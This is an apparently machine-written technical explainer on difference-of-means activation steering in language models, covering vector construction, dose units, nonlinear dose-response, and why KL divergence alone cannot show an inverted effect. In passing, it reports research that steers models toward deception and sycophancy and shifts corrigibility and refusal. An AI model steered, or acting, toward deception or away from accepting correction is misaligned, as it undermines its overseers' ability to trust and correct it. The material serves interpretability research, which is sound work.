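# Difference-of-means activation steering: when a steering direction transfers across models and when its effect inverts

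## Activations, steering and how its effects are measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights and prompt unchanged. To get more cheerful text, for example, a person adds a steering vector, a list of numbers associated with cheerfulness in that model, to the activations as the model generates text. A common choice of vector is the difference of means, which is the model's average activation on texts that show a property minus its average activation on texts that do not.

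McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, ran experiments on small models and proposed a rule for when a steering vector computed in one model works in another. On his account, two models that share their input and output weights also share certain internal directions. Under his rule, a vector along those directions transfers cleanly, one that lies partly outside them transfers in part, and any other vector has an inverted effect.

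### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. For each token in the text, it keeps a vector of d numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The number d, called the model's width, is 64 in McCann's toy model and 512 in Pythia-70m, a public model with about 70 million weights that he also used. In large models, it can be in the tens of thousands.

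The embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a starting vector. Each layer in turn computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens' vectors, and a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

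At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Removing all the layers leaves a model in which W_U acts directly on the output of W_E. Elhage and colleagues note that this model can at best predict the next token from the current one.

An activation, in what follows, is the value h of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Steering picks a layer and one or more positions and replaces h there with

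$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where v is the steering vector and α is a number, the coefficient. A negative α pushes the other way. The dose is the coefficient times the vector's length. Every later layer then works on the altered state as if it had arisen in the ordinary way. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) writes the step so that the likeness is plain: the next state is the old state, plus the layer's own output, plus the scaled steering vector.

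Studies add the vector in different ways, which matters when comparing their results. Some add it at a few positions in the prompt, others at every position after the prompt. Some scale it to the activation h. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, multiply a vector of length 1 by the length of h, so their coefficient is a fraction of the activation's length. The plain formula adds the same αv whether or not the model already shows the behaviour, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises. Steering also requires access to the model's internals at every step of generation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tries to avoid this by searching for text that produces the same activations when appended to the prompt.

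The method in its present form dates from 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the scaled difference to its activations on other prompts. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads towards truthful answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023; often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged the difference over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of using one. By 2026 the technique was familiar enough that *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) classed it as a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting.

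### Length, cosine, projection and rotation

Two dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Take the vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector a has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and b also has length 5.

The cosine of two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way, whatever their lengths. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. For a and b this gives (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. Vectors in the same direction have cosine 1, vectors at right angles 0, and opposite vectors −1. Unlike in the plane, almost any two random directions in a space with many dimensions are close to right angles. Their cosine has a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 0.04 at width 512. A cosine of 0.3 at that width is therefore much larger than expected by chance,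 even though it looks small.

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding some chosen directions, such as a line through the origin in the plane. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the nearest point to it in that subspace. Projecting a = (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 4). Their squared lengths, 9 and 16, add up to the original 25, so 36% of a's squared length lies along the horizontal axis. The same calculation measures how much a steering vector overlaps with a set of directions. A random vector in d dimensions has, on average, a share k/d of its squared length in a k-dimensional subspace, so an overlap is hard to interpret without comparing it with this chance level.

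An orthogonal matrix preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. For example, a quarter turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so a = (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3) and b = (4, 3) becomes (−3, 4). Both still have length 5, and the cosine between them is still 0.96, but the cosine between a and its own image is 0. Two models could have the same internal layout, rotated relative to each other. The lengths and angles within each model would then match, but a vector copied from one model to the other could point in an unrelated direction.

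Reflections are also orthogonal transformations. The matrix that sends (x, y) to (x, −y) reverses only the vertical axis. If it related two models, a steering vector along the horizontal axis would mean the same in both, and one along the vertical axis would mean the opposite. The vector a = (3, 4), which has a component along each axis, becomes (3, −4), and its cosine similarity with the original is −0.28.

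### Effects with a sign and effects without one

The most direct measure of steering is the on-target effect, which is how far the target behaviour shifts relative to the unsteered model. The effect is positive if the behaviour shifts in the intended direction and negative if it shifts in the opposite direction.

Researchers measure the effect of steering in several ways. One is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of another. Because the softmax divides by the same sum for every answer, log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' raw scores, which is easy to read off. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to the related technique of overwriting activations, uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and tracks the scores of "Rome" and "Paris". A change in accuracy on a set of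 questions also shows the direction of the effect, but more coarsely, because accuracy changes only when the top answer does. If there are more than two answers, a fall in accuracy doesn't show which wrong answer gained. For free text, a judge can score the output. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed.

The same team's multiple-choice tests on Llama 2 13B Chat can detect a steering effect in either direction. Without steering, the model gave the "corrigible" answers, those that accept correction or modification, an average probability of 0.57. Adding the corrigibility vector with a coefficient of 1 raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector with a coefficient of 1 lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, the opposite of the intended effect, though a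 drop of 0.03 on 50 test questions may well be noise.

The other kind of measurement asks how much the model's output changed in any respect at all. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with it, q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it does not show whether steering pushed the output in the intended direction or the opposite one.

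For example, a model of width 2 might have a vocabulary of three words, "good", "bad" and "chair". Its unembedding weights set the score of "good" to the first entry of the final vector, "bad" to minus the first entry, and "chair" to the second entry. If the final vector is (0, −0.69), the scores are 0, 0 and −0.69, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The steering vector for positive sentiment is (1, 0). The table compares adding it, subtracting it, and adding a vector unrelated to sentiment.

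| Intervention | "good" | "bad" | "chair" | Log-odds, "good" against "bad" | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 0.69 × (1, 0) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | +1.39 | 0.182 |
| Subtract 0.69 × (1, 0) | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | −1.39 | 0.182 |
| Add 1.35 × (0, 1) | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.491 | 0 | 0.182 |

For the second row, the sum is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.667) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.167) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.167), or −0.204 + 0.350 + 0.036. The third row has the same terms with "good" and "bad" exchanged. So two opposite interventions and an irrelevant one produce the same divergence, and only the log-odds column distinguishes them.

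The example is symmetrical by design, but small doses of v and −v generally produce nearly equal KL divergences. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at a dose of zero, and near that minimum it grows approximately with the square of α, so changing the sign of α makes little difference. At larger doses, v and −v can disturb a model by different amounts, but KL divergence still measures only the size of the disturbance.

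KL divergence is still useful if it is reported with a signed measure. Li and colleagues reported truthfulness as their result and used KL divergence on ordinary web text to check how far the steered model had drifted from its normal output. Sadeghi and Becker adjust the strength of each direction until the average divergence on neutral sentences reaches a set value, and only then compare the steering effects, so that no direction looks better merely because it was applied more strongly. They add that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on the task.

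KL divergence measures how much steering changes a model's output distribution, but not the direction of the change. McCann measured steering in Pythia-70m by KL divergence, found larger values in the other models than in the one his vectors came from, and described the transfer as inverted. The larger values show only that the vectors changed the other models' outputs more, which is compatible with any of the last three rows of the table.

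### Source models, target models and training seeds

The source model is the one in which researchers compute a steering vector, and the target model is the one to which they apply it. If the models have different widths, researchers must first map the vector into the target's activation space. If both have width d, they can copy the vector's d numbers unchanged and test its effect.

The cleanest test of copying a steering direction between models uses two models of the same design that differ only in their training seed. The seed is a number that fixes a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, adding to the one that already existed at each size. They did this because conclusions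 from a single training run may be misleading or incomplete.

In their results, average accuracy at a given model size was generally consistent across seeds, except in two outlying runs at 410 million parameters. Individual answers were less consistent. On two sets of science questions, the final models' agreement with the original run was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two seeds can therefore have nearly the same accuracy while getting different questions right, which is one reason to test a transferred vector in several target models.

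## The difference of means as a steering direction

A difference-of-means vector is the model's mean activation on one set of texts minus its mean activation on another, so computing it requires no training. The vector's effect depends heavily on which texts are used and which token positions the activations are taken from.

### Building the vector

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect texts that show the property and texts that do not, as alike as possible in every other respect.
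2. Run the model on each text and record the residual stream h at one layer and one token position, such as the last token. Some researchers average over all the tokens instead.
3. Average the recorded vectors within each group. This gives two means, μ₁ for texts with the property and μ₀ for texts without it.
4. Subtract one from the other: Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.
5. If desired, rescale Δμ to length 1.

If the texts come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the two means. Pairing is still useful because when both texts in a pair contain the same question, most of the question's contribution to the two means cancels in the subtraction.

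The sets of texts can be small. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used 128 prompts per group, and *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 72. The best layer and token position vary between models. Cheng and colleagues computed vectors at many layers and positions, and the best came from layer 15 at the last prompt token for Gemma 2 2B and from layer 20 at the eighth token from the end for Qwen 3 8B.

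The source of the activations matters as much as the arithmetic. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the texts and token positions from which they took activations. They tried 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee or writing with many emoji, in three models, and counted an output as a success if it showed the target and stayed readable. Activations from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, before any answer, gave an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for activations averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour. These figures pool the difference of means with other ways of constructing a vector. The paper's explanation is that a state just before the answer reflects what the model is about to do, while a state within the answer mostly reflects what it has already written.

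The same coefficient can mean very different steering strengths, depending on whether the vector has been rescaled. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, kept the vector at full length, so a coefficient of 1 added exactly the average gap between the groups. Wu and colleagues rescaled it to length 1 and then chose a strength for each property.

### The direction that best detects the property

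A direction can also serve as a probe, which detects whether a text has the property. The probe's score is the dot product of the direction and the text's activation, and a high score indicates the property. The difference of means is often not the best direction for detection, as an example with eight texts in a model of width 2 shows.

| Texts | Activations | First entry | First entry minus second |
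|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheerful | (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 3), (2, 3) | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| Cheerful | (8, 5), (4, 1), (7, 3), (5, 3) | 8, 4, 7, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 2 |

The means are (3, 3) and (6, 3), so Δμ = (3, 0), which points along the first entry. The first entry is an imperfect detector, because one text that is not cheerful scores 5 and one cheerful text scores 4. A common measure of detection is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the first entry gives 0.875. The first entry minus the second separates the texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

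The second entry helps even though its average is the same in both groups, because the two entries tend to rise and fall together within each group. A high first entry could come from cheerfulness or from this shared variation, and subtracting the second entry removes much of the shared part.

The Fisher discriminant makes this correction in general. It multiplies Δμ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, Σ_W, which holds the variance of each entry within the groups and the covariance between entries:

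$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ -2 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6\\-6\end{pmatrix}$$

The result points along (1, −1), at 45° to the difference of means. If the covariance were zero instead of 2, the two directions would be the same. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, no score has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant.

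Steering differs from detection because its effect depends on how later layers respond to the change. Suppose the log-odds of a cheerful reply equal the first entry. A dose of 1 along Δμ then raises them by 1. The same dose along the discriminant, (1, −1), raises them by only 0.71 and also lowers the second entry by 0.71, which may alter something unrelated. If the log-odds instead equalled the first entry minus the second, the discriminant would steer better, raising them by 1.41 compared with 1 for Δμ. If they equalled the first entry plus twice the second, adding the discriminant would make replies less cheerful, even though it is a perfect detector. The eight activations are the same in all three cases, so detection alone doesn't show which direction to add.

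There is still some reason to expect the difference of means to steer well. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of all the activations gives a vector along Δμ, a general result that Sadeghi and Becker apply to language models. In the example, texts with higher discriminant scores differ from the others, on average, only in the first entry. Adding Δμ therefore imitates the change that accompanies the property in ordinary text, whereas adding the discriminant can produce combinations of entries that rarely occur in the model's activations.

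### Between the discriminant and the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker tested the two uses in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, with truthfulness and sentiment as the properties. They built a continuous family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects the direction. At λ = 0 the formula gives the Fisher discriminant, and as λ grows the direction approaches Δμ. λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the eight-text example, the angle to Δμ falls from 45° at λ = 0 to 25° at τ and 5° at 10τ. The real models need a λ above zero because they have more dimensions than there were texts, so Σ_W has no inverse.

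They compared the directions at a fixed level of side effects, set as a KL divergence on neutral sentences of between 0.001 and 0.003 nats, depending on the model and property. For truthfulness, they measured the on-target effect as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible".

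Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at Δμ. Steering was strongest much closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the effect of three directions as a multiple of the effect of Δμ at the same budget.

| Property | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
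| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Assuming that only the part of the push along Δμ changes the behaviour explains much of the pattern. Directions near the detection end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the budget allowed them only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength, too little to compensate. Conversely, Gemma's difference of means barely detected either property, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, yet adding it still changed the behaviour.

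The best steering directions lay closer to Δμ than the best detectors did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, property and layer, with ten layers tested in each model. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where Δμ did not steer at all. This count allowed the two ranges of near-best directions to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they did not.

The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews had 27% to 56% more effect than Δμ on another set. The researchers had computed these directions from long review extracts but steered on short prompts. When they used the short prompts for both, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction passed their 10% gain threshold at the main layer, though some did at other layers. The difference of means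 is therefore a reasonable default, but not necessarily the best direction. They also measured shifts in probability, which do not necessarily change a model's answer.

### Comparisons with other methods

Im and Li give a theoretical argument for the difference of means. They consider pairs of activations, h₊ with the property and h₋ without it, and ask which single vector v brings the second closest to the first, minimising the average of

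$$\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

The answer is the average difference, because a mean minimises the average squared distance to a set of points. In the eight-text example, adding (3, 0) moves every activation in the top row exactly onto one in the bottom row. But the theorem is only about distances between activations, so it does not prove that the vector has the best effect on the output.

They also compared the methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion weights. The alternatives included the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the direction in which those differences vary most, and the weight vector of a trained classifier. On multiple-choice questions, the difference of means gave the target answer the highest average probability for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, that probability was 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for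 the principal component. A principal component can miss the intended property because the differences may vary most in some unrelated way.

The doses in this comparison were unequal because the classifier's vector was much shorter and the largest multiplier was 3, so some of its deficit may come from a weaker push. In free-text answers, the classifier did best on three of the seven behaviours. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector is constructed to move activations without the property towards those with it, without accounting for its effect on activations that already have the property.

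Wu and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
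| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which learns features without labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the trained probe detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference of means steered better. This agrees with the separation Sadeghi and Becker found. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than either.

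That ranking dates from early 2025. Cheng and colleagues cite work from the same year in which trained steering vectors outperform the difference of means and compete with prompting and fine-tuning. Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors clearly beat Δμ, so the near-tie in detection is not general either. The tasks differ. In the 500-concept comparison, a classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914, so much of the detection task required little more than vocabulary.

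### How the added vector reaches the output

An added vector can affect the output by two routes. The direct route runs along the residual stream, which carries αv forward to the final state. There the unembedding matrix converts it into a change in scores. Leaving aside the normalisation that most models apply just before this step, the score of token i changes by

$$\alpha\, u_i \cdot v$$

where uᵢ is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Listing the tokens with the largest products gives a quick impression of what a vector promotes.

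Steering also acts indirectly, because the later layers compute different updates from the altered state. In these layers, attention scores determine which tokens to take information from, and attention values determine what information to take. Cheng and colleagues tested the two separately in three models of 2 to 8 billion weights, for a single behaviour, refusal. When they held the attention scores at their unsteered values, steering lost an average of 8.83% of its performance, and at most 15% in any one test. Holding the attention values fixed instead reduced performance by 64%, and removing the vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward networks reduced it by 45%. These interventions overlap, so the losses can't be added together.

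For this behaviour, the vector mainly changed the information that attention moved between tokens and what the feed-forward networks computed. It had little effect on how much attention each token received. Each attention head multiplies v by its own fixed matrix and adds the result, which has the same direction whatever the text. Some of these results promoted words related to refusal even when v itself promoted only meaningless tokens, so the tokens a vector promotes directly can be a poor guide to what it does.

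They also compared the difference of means with two trained vectors. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but all three vectors acted through largely the same connections, so a low cosine between two steering vectors does not show that they work differently. Because the vectors act indirectly, transfer between models also requires the target model's later layers to respond to the vector as the source model's do.

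### What else the subtraction picks up

Subtracting the means removes only what both groups have in common on average. Suppose the cheerful texts in the example also contained more exclamation marks, and this raised their average second entry by 2. The difference of means would become (3, 2), and punctuation would account for 4/13, or 31%, of its squared length. Adding more texts of the same kind would not remove this component, because the imbalance would remain.

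Wording is one likely source of such a component. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the texts containing a concept, but had the model they planned to steer write the texts without it. The two sets of texts also answered different instructions. Their differences of means may therefore partly reflect which model wrote the texts and what the texts were about, although the study did not measure how much.

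Format can enter the vector in the same way. In the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, the two texts end in different answer letters, so the vector can contain a component for the letter. Ye and colleagues point out that activations just before an answer also reflect the chat format and the user's question. To address this, they use tail subtraction, which takes the activation on a prompt that sets up the target behaviour and subtracts the activation on a matched prompt with the same ending but no set-up. If the replies that show a property are longer, the difference of means can also include any representation the model has of length.

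The labels used to build a vector may also not describe what it separates. Sadeghi and Becker built a vector for "unknown" from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts, minus questions that it answered correctly at least once. The model had declined to answer between 68% and 92% of the questions in the first group, so the vector mostly separated declining from answering correctly. Adding it raised the rate of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. They did not build a vector from wrong answers alone, which would have helped to distinguish a direction for not having the answer from one for declining to give it.

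## How the effect depends on the dose

Doubling the coefficient α doubles the dose, α‖v‖, but seldom doubles the effect. The effect grows roughly in proportion to the dose at small doses, then levels off and often shrinks at larger ones. A comparison of two vectors, or of one vector in two models, can therefore give different results at different doses.

### Units of dose

A coefficient can multiply the raw vector or a vector of length 1, or it can be a fraction, η, of the activation's length. The conversions between these units are

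$$c_{\text{unit}} = c_{\text{raw}}\,\|v\|, \qquad \eta = \frac{c_{\text{unit}}}{\|h\|}$$

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied a model that handles images and text. At three layers, the model's activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, and the difference-of-means vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. The table converts three doses for an activation of length 350 and a vector of length 50, both within these ranges.

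| Dose | Coefficient on the raw vector | Coefficient on the unit vector | Fraction of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap between the group means | 1 | 50 | 0.14 |
| One fifth of the activation's length | 1.4 | 70 | 0.20 |
| The activation's full length | 7 | 350 | 1 |

A coefficient of 1 therefore adds a length of 50, 1 or 350, depending on the unit. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses the gap between means as its unit because a full activation length would have been about seven times as large as any contrast in its data and was expected to produce degenerate text.

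Raw coefficients favour longer vectors. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, compared refusal vectors whose lengths ranged from 2.77 to 5.92 in one model. At a raw coefficient of 1, the longest vector adds 2.1 times as much as the shortest. It would look about twice as strong even if both had the same effect per unit of length. To avoid this, they set the raw coefficient to

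$$c_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\alpha s}{\|v\|}$$

where s is a constant for each model, 1.36 in this one. A nominal dose of α = 5 then adds a length of 6.8 whatever the vector, which takes a raw coefficient of 2.46 for the shortest and 1.15 for the longest.

Doses are also hard to compare between layers or models because activations differ in length. Activations are longer in larger models, so a vector of the same length has a weaker effect there (*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, 2026). *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the vector to a fraction, from 0 to 1, of the length of each token's activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead normalizes by the average activation length at the layer, so that every token receives the same addition.

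### Why the response bends

If the score for the target behaviour is a smooth function S of the activation, then for small α

$$S(h + \alpha v) \approx S(h) + \alpha\,\nabla S(h)\cdot v$$

The effect is proportional to α, and its sign depends on whether S rises or falls along v. Three features of a transformer make this relationship nonlinear as α grows.

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward step, and again before the unembedding. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length, so these steps depend on the direction of h + αv but not its length. If h has length 10 and lies at right angles to v, a dose of 10 turns it by 45°. Doubling the dose to 20 turns it only another 18°, and no dose can turn it by more than 90°.

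As the sum turns towards v, the original activation h also makes up less of it, and the information about the prompt shrinks too. h accounts for 20% of the sum's squared length when the dose is twice the length of h, and 1% when the dose is ten times that length.

The softmax also limits the effect, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Increasing an answer's log-odds by 1 raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.95 to 0.98.

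A small example combines all three. A model of width 2 completes the sentence "The film was". The first entry of its final vector represents cheerfulness, and the second represents the film. The unsteered vector is (0, 10), and the steering vector is (1, 0). After the addition, the model rescales the result to length 2 and uses it to score three words. The score for "wonderful" is the sum of the two entries, and the score for "terrible" is the second minus the first. The score for "birthday", a cheerful word that does not fit the sentence, is k times the first entry. The target is the probability of "wonderful".

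| Dose, as a fraction of the activation's length | Log-odds, "wonderful" against "terrible" | Probability of "wonderful", k = 1 | Probability of "wonderful", k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3.58 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 3.92 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Limit at very large doses | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

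The log-odds grow almost in proportion to the dose up to 0.2. The probability of "wonderful" rises as it replaces "terrible", then falls because the entry for the film shrinks and "birthday" gains.

With k = 1, the probability of "wonderful" falls from 0.77 to 0.50 but stays above its unsteered value of 0.47, so the extra steering weakens the effect without reversing it. With k = 1.5, the effect reverses only at doses above about 2.3, where the probability falls below 0.47. The log-odds of "wonderful" against "terrible" never reverse in either case. Claiming a reversal therefore requires an unsteered baseline and a stated measure.

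### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of these curves for difference-of-means vectors in a simplified model. The model stores one vector per context and multiplies it by an output matrix, with no layers or normalisation. Its vocabulary is split into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and each context contains tokens from a single group. A token is more likely after a context from its own group than after a context from another group. They also assumed that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

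Under these assumptions, the steered probability of a token z has a simple form:

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts that show the property, minus its average after contexts that do not. The model's scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so subtracting mean activations also subtracts mean log-probabilities.

As α increases, log p_α(z) changes at a rate equal to M(z) minus the average of M under the current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, which raises that average. A token's probability therefore rises until the average exceeds its own M, and then falls. Most tokens follow this pattern, and those outside the target concept peak at a lower α than those inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. Where each token peaks also depends on the prompt, so the best dose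 for one prompt may be wrong for another.

In the simplified model, by contrast, the total probability of the target concept keeps rising with the dose, along an S-shaped curve. Any fall in that total must therefore come from something the simplified model leaves out.

Their third result is that cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability a model gives to the true next token, grows with α² near α = 0, whichever way the vector points. They conclude that steering necessarily harms general performance. This conclusion assumes perfect training, which puts the unsteered model at the lowest possible loss. A real model is not exactly at that minimum for every kind of text, so the theorem does not rule out a small improvement.

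For actual transformers, they proved that as the dose grows very large, normalisation makes the output scores approach those of the steering vector alone, which are W_U applied to the normalised v. In this limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

They tested the predictions on eleven language models. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the dose moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large doses. A judge model's ratings of whether the concept was present mostly followed the S-shape. In the exceptions, punctuation marks could become the most likely next tokens, and the text degenerated.

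At α = 200, the most likely tokens were mostly words about the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. For lying, they included "truth". A large dose can therefore make a model repeat a topic's vocabulary without showing the behaviour.

### Angle and length

The same dose can have different effects on two tokens in one sentence. Suppose their activations have lengths of 10 and 20 and are both perpendicular to v. A dose of 10 raises the first activation's cosine with v from 0 to 0.71 and the second's from 0 to 0.45. It also increases their lengths to 14.1 and 22.4.

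In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated how steering changes an activation's angle from how it changes its length. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights and datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to equal length detected these properties nearly as well as probes trained on the original activations, whereas probes trained only on the length did little better than chance. So the information about these properties lies mainly in the angle.

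Length still affected the quality of the output. One experiment fixed every token's cosine with v and varied only the length of the steered activation. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 1.2 times as long lowered perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the original length. The task scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. For an activation at right angles to v, ordinary addition needs a dose of 0.98 times the activation's length to reach that cosine, which makes the activation 1.4 times as long.

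One possible reason length matters, even though each later layer normalises its input, is that those layers add their updates to the unnormalised residual stream, where a given update turns a longer vector less. Aparin and Gaintseva instead suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered property, but they did not test this directly. When they used one fixed coefficient for all tokens, restoring the original length after steering made little difference. They steered at only one layer in each model.

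### Fifty behaviours in one model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports dose-response curves for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included personality traits, formatting styles, public figures, misaligned behaviours such as deception, and personas such as a pirate. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak built a difference-of-means vector from five prompts that called for it and five that did not, each combined with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

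Trait expression typically peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell as the coefficient increased, approaching zero at large values. A minority of behaviours, mainly formatting and style, kept improving with stronger steering. Steering toward public figures worked worst, and the quality of the replies began to decline at a low coefficient.

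The ranking of the other categories is less certain. In the coefficient sweep, personas peaked higher than personality traits. In a separate comparison with prompting, however, steering averaged 91 on personality traits and only 67 on personas. Prompting the same model scored 88 and 89, respectively.

The same coefficient also gives different doses across the 50 behaviours. As Bas and Novak describe the method, the coefficient multiplies the unnormalised difference of means, whose length varies between behaviours. A peak at a low coefficient could therefore mean that the behaviour is fragile or just that its vector is long.

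The same problem affects their finding that vectors built from more examples tolerate larger coefficients. The gap between the groups shrank as they added examples, so they needed a larger coefficient to reach the same dose. Better estimates of the direction may also have helped, but the raw coefficients aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Large coefficients did worse than moderate ones, but the sweep started at a coefficient of 1, so it didn't compare them with no steering. The falling curves are therefore not evidence of sign reversal.

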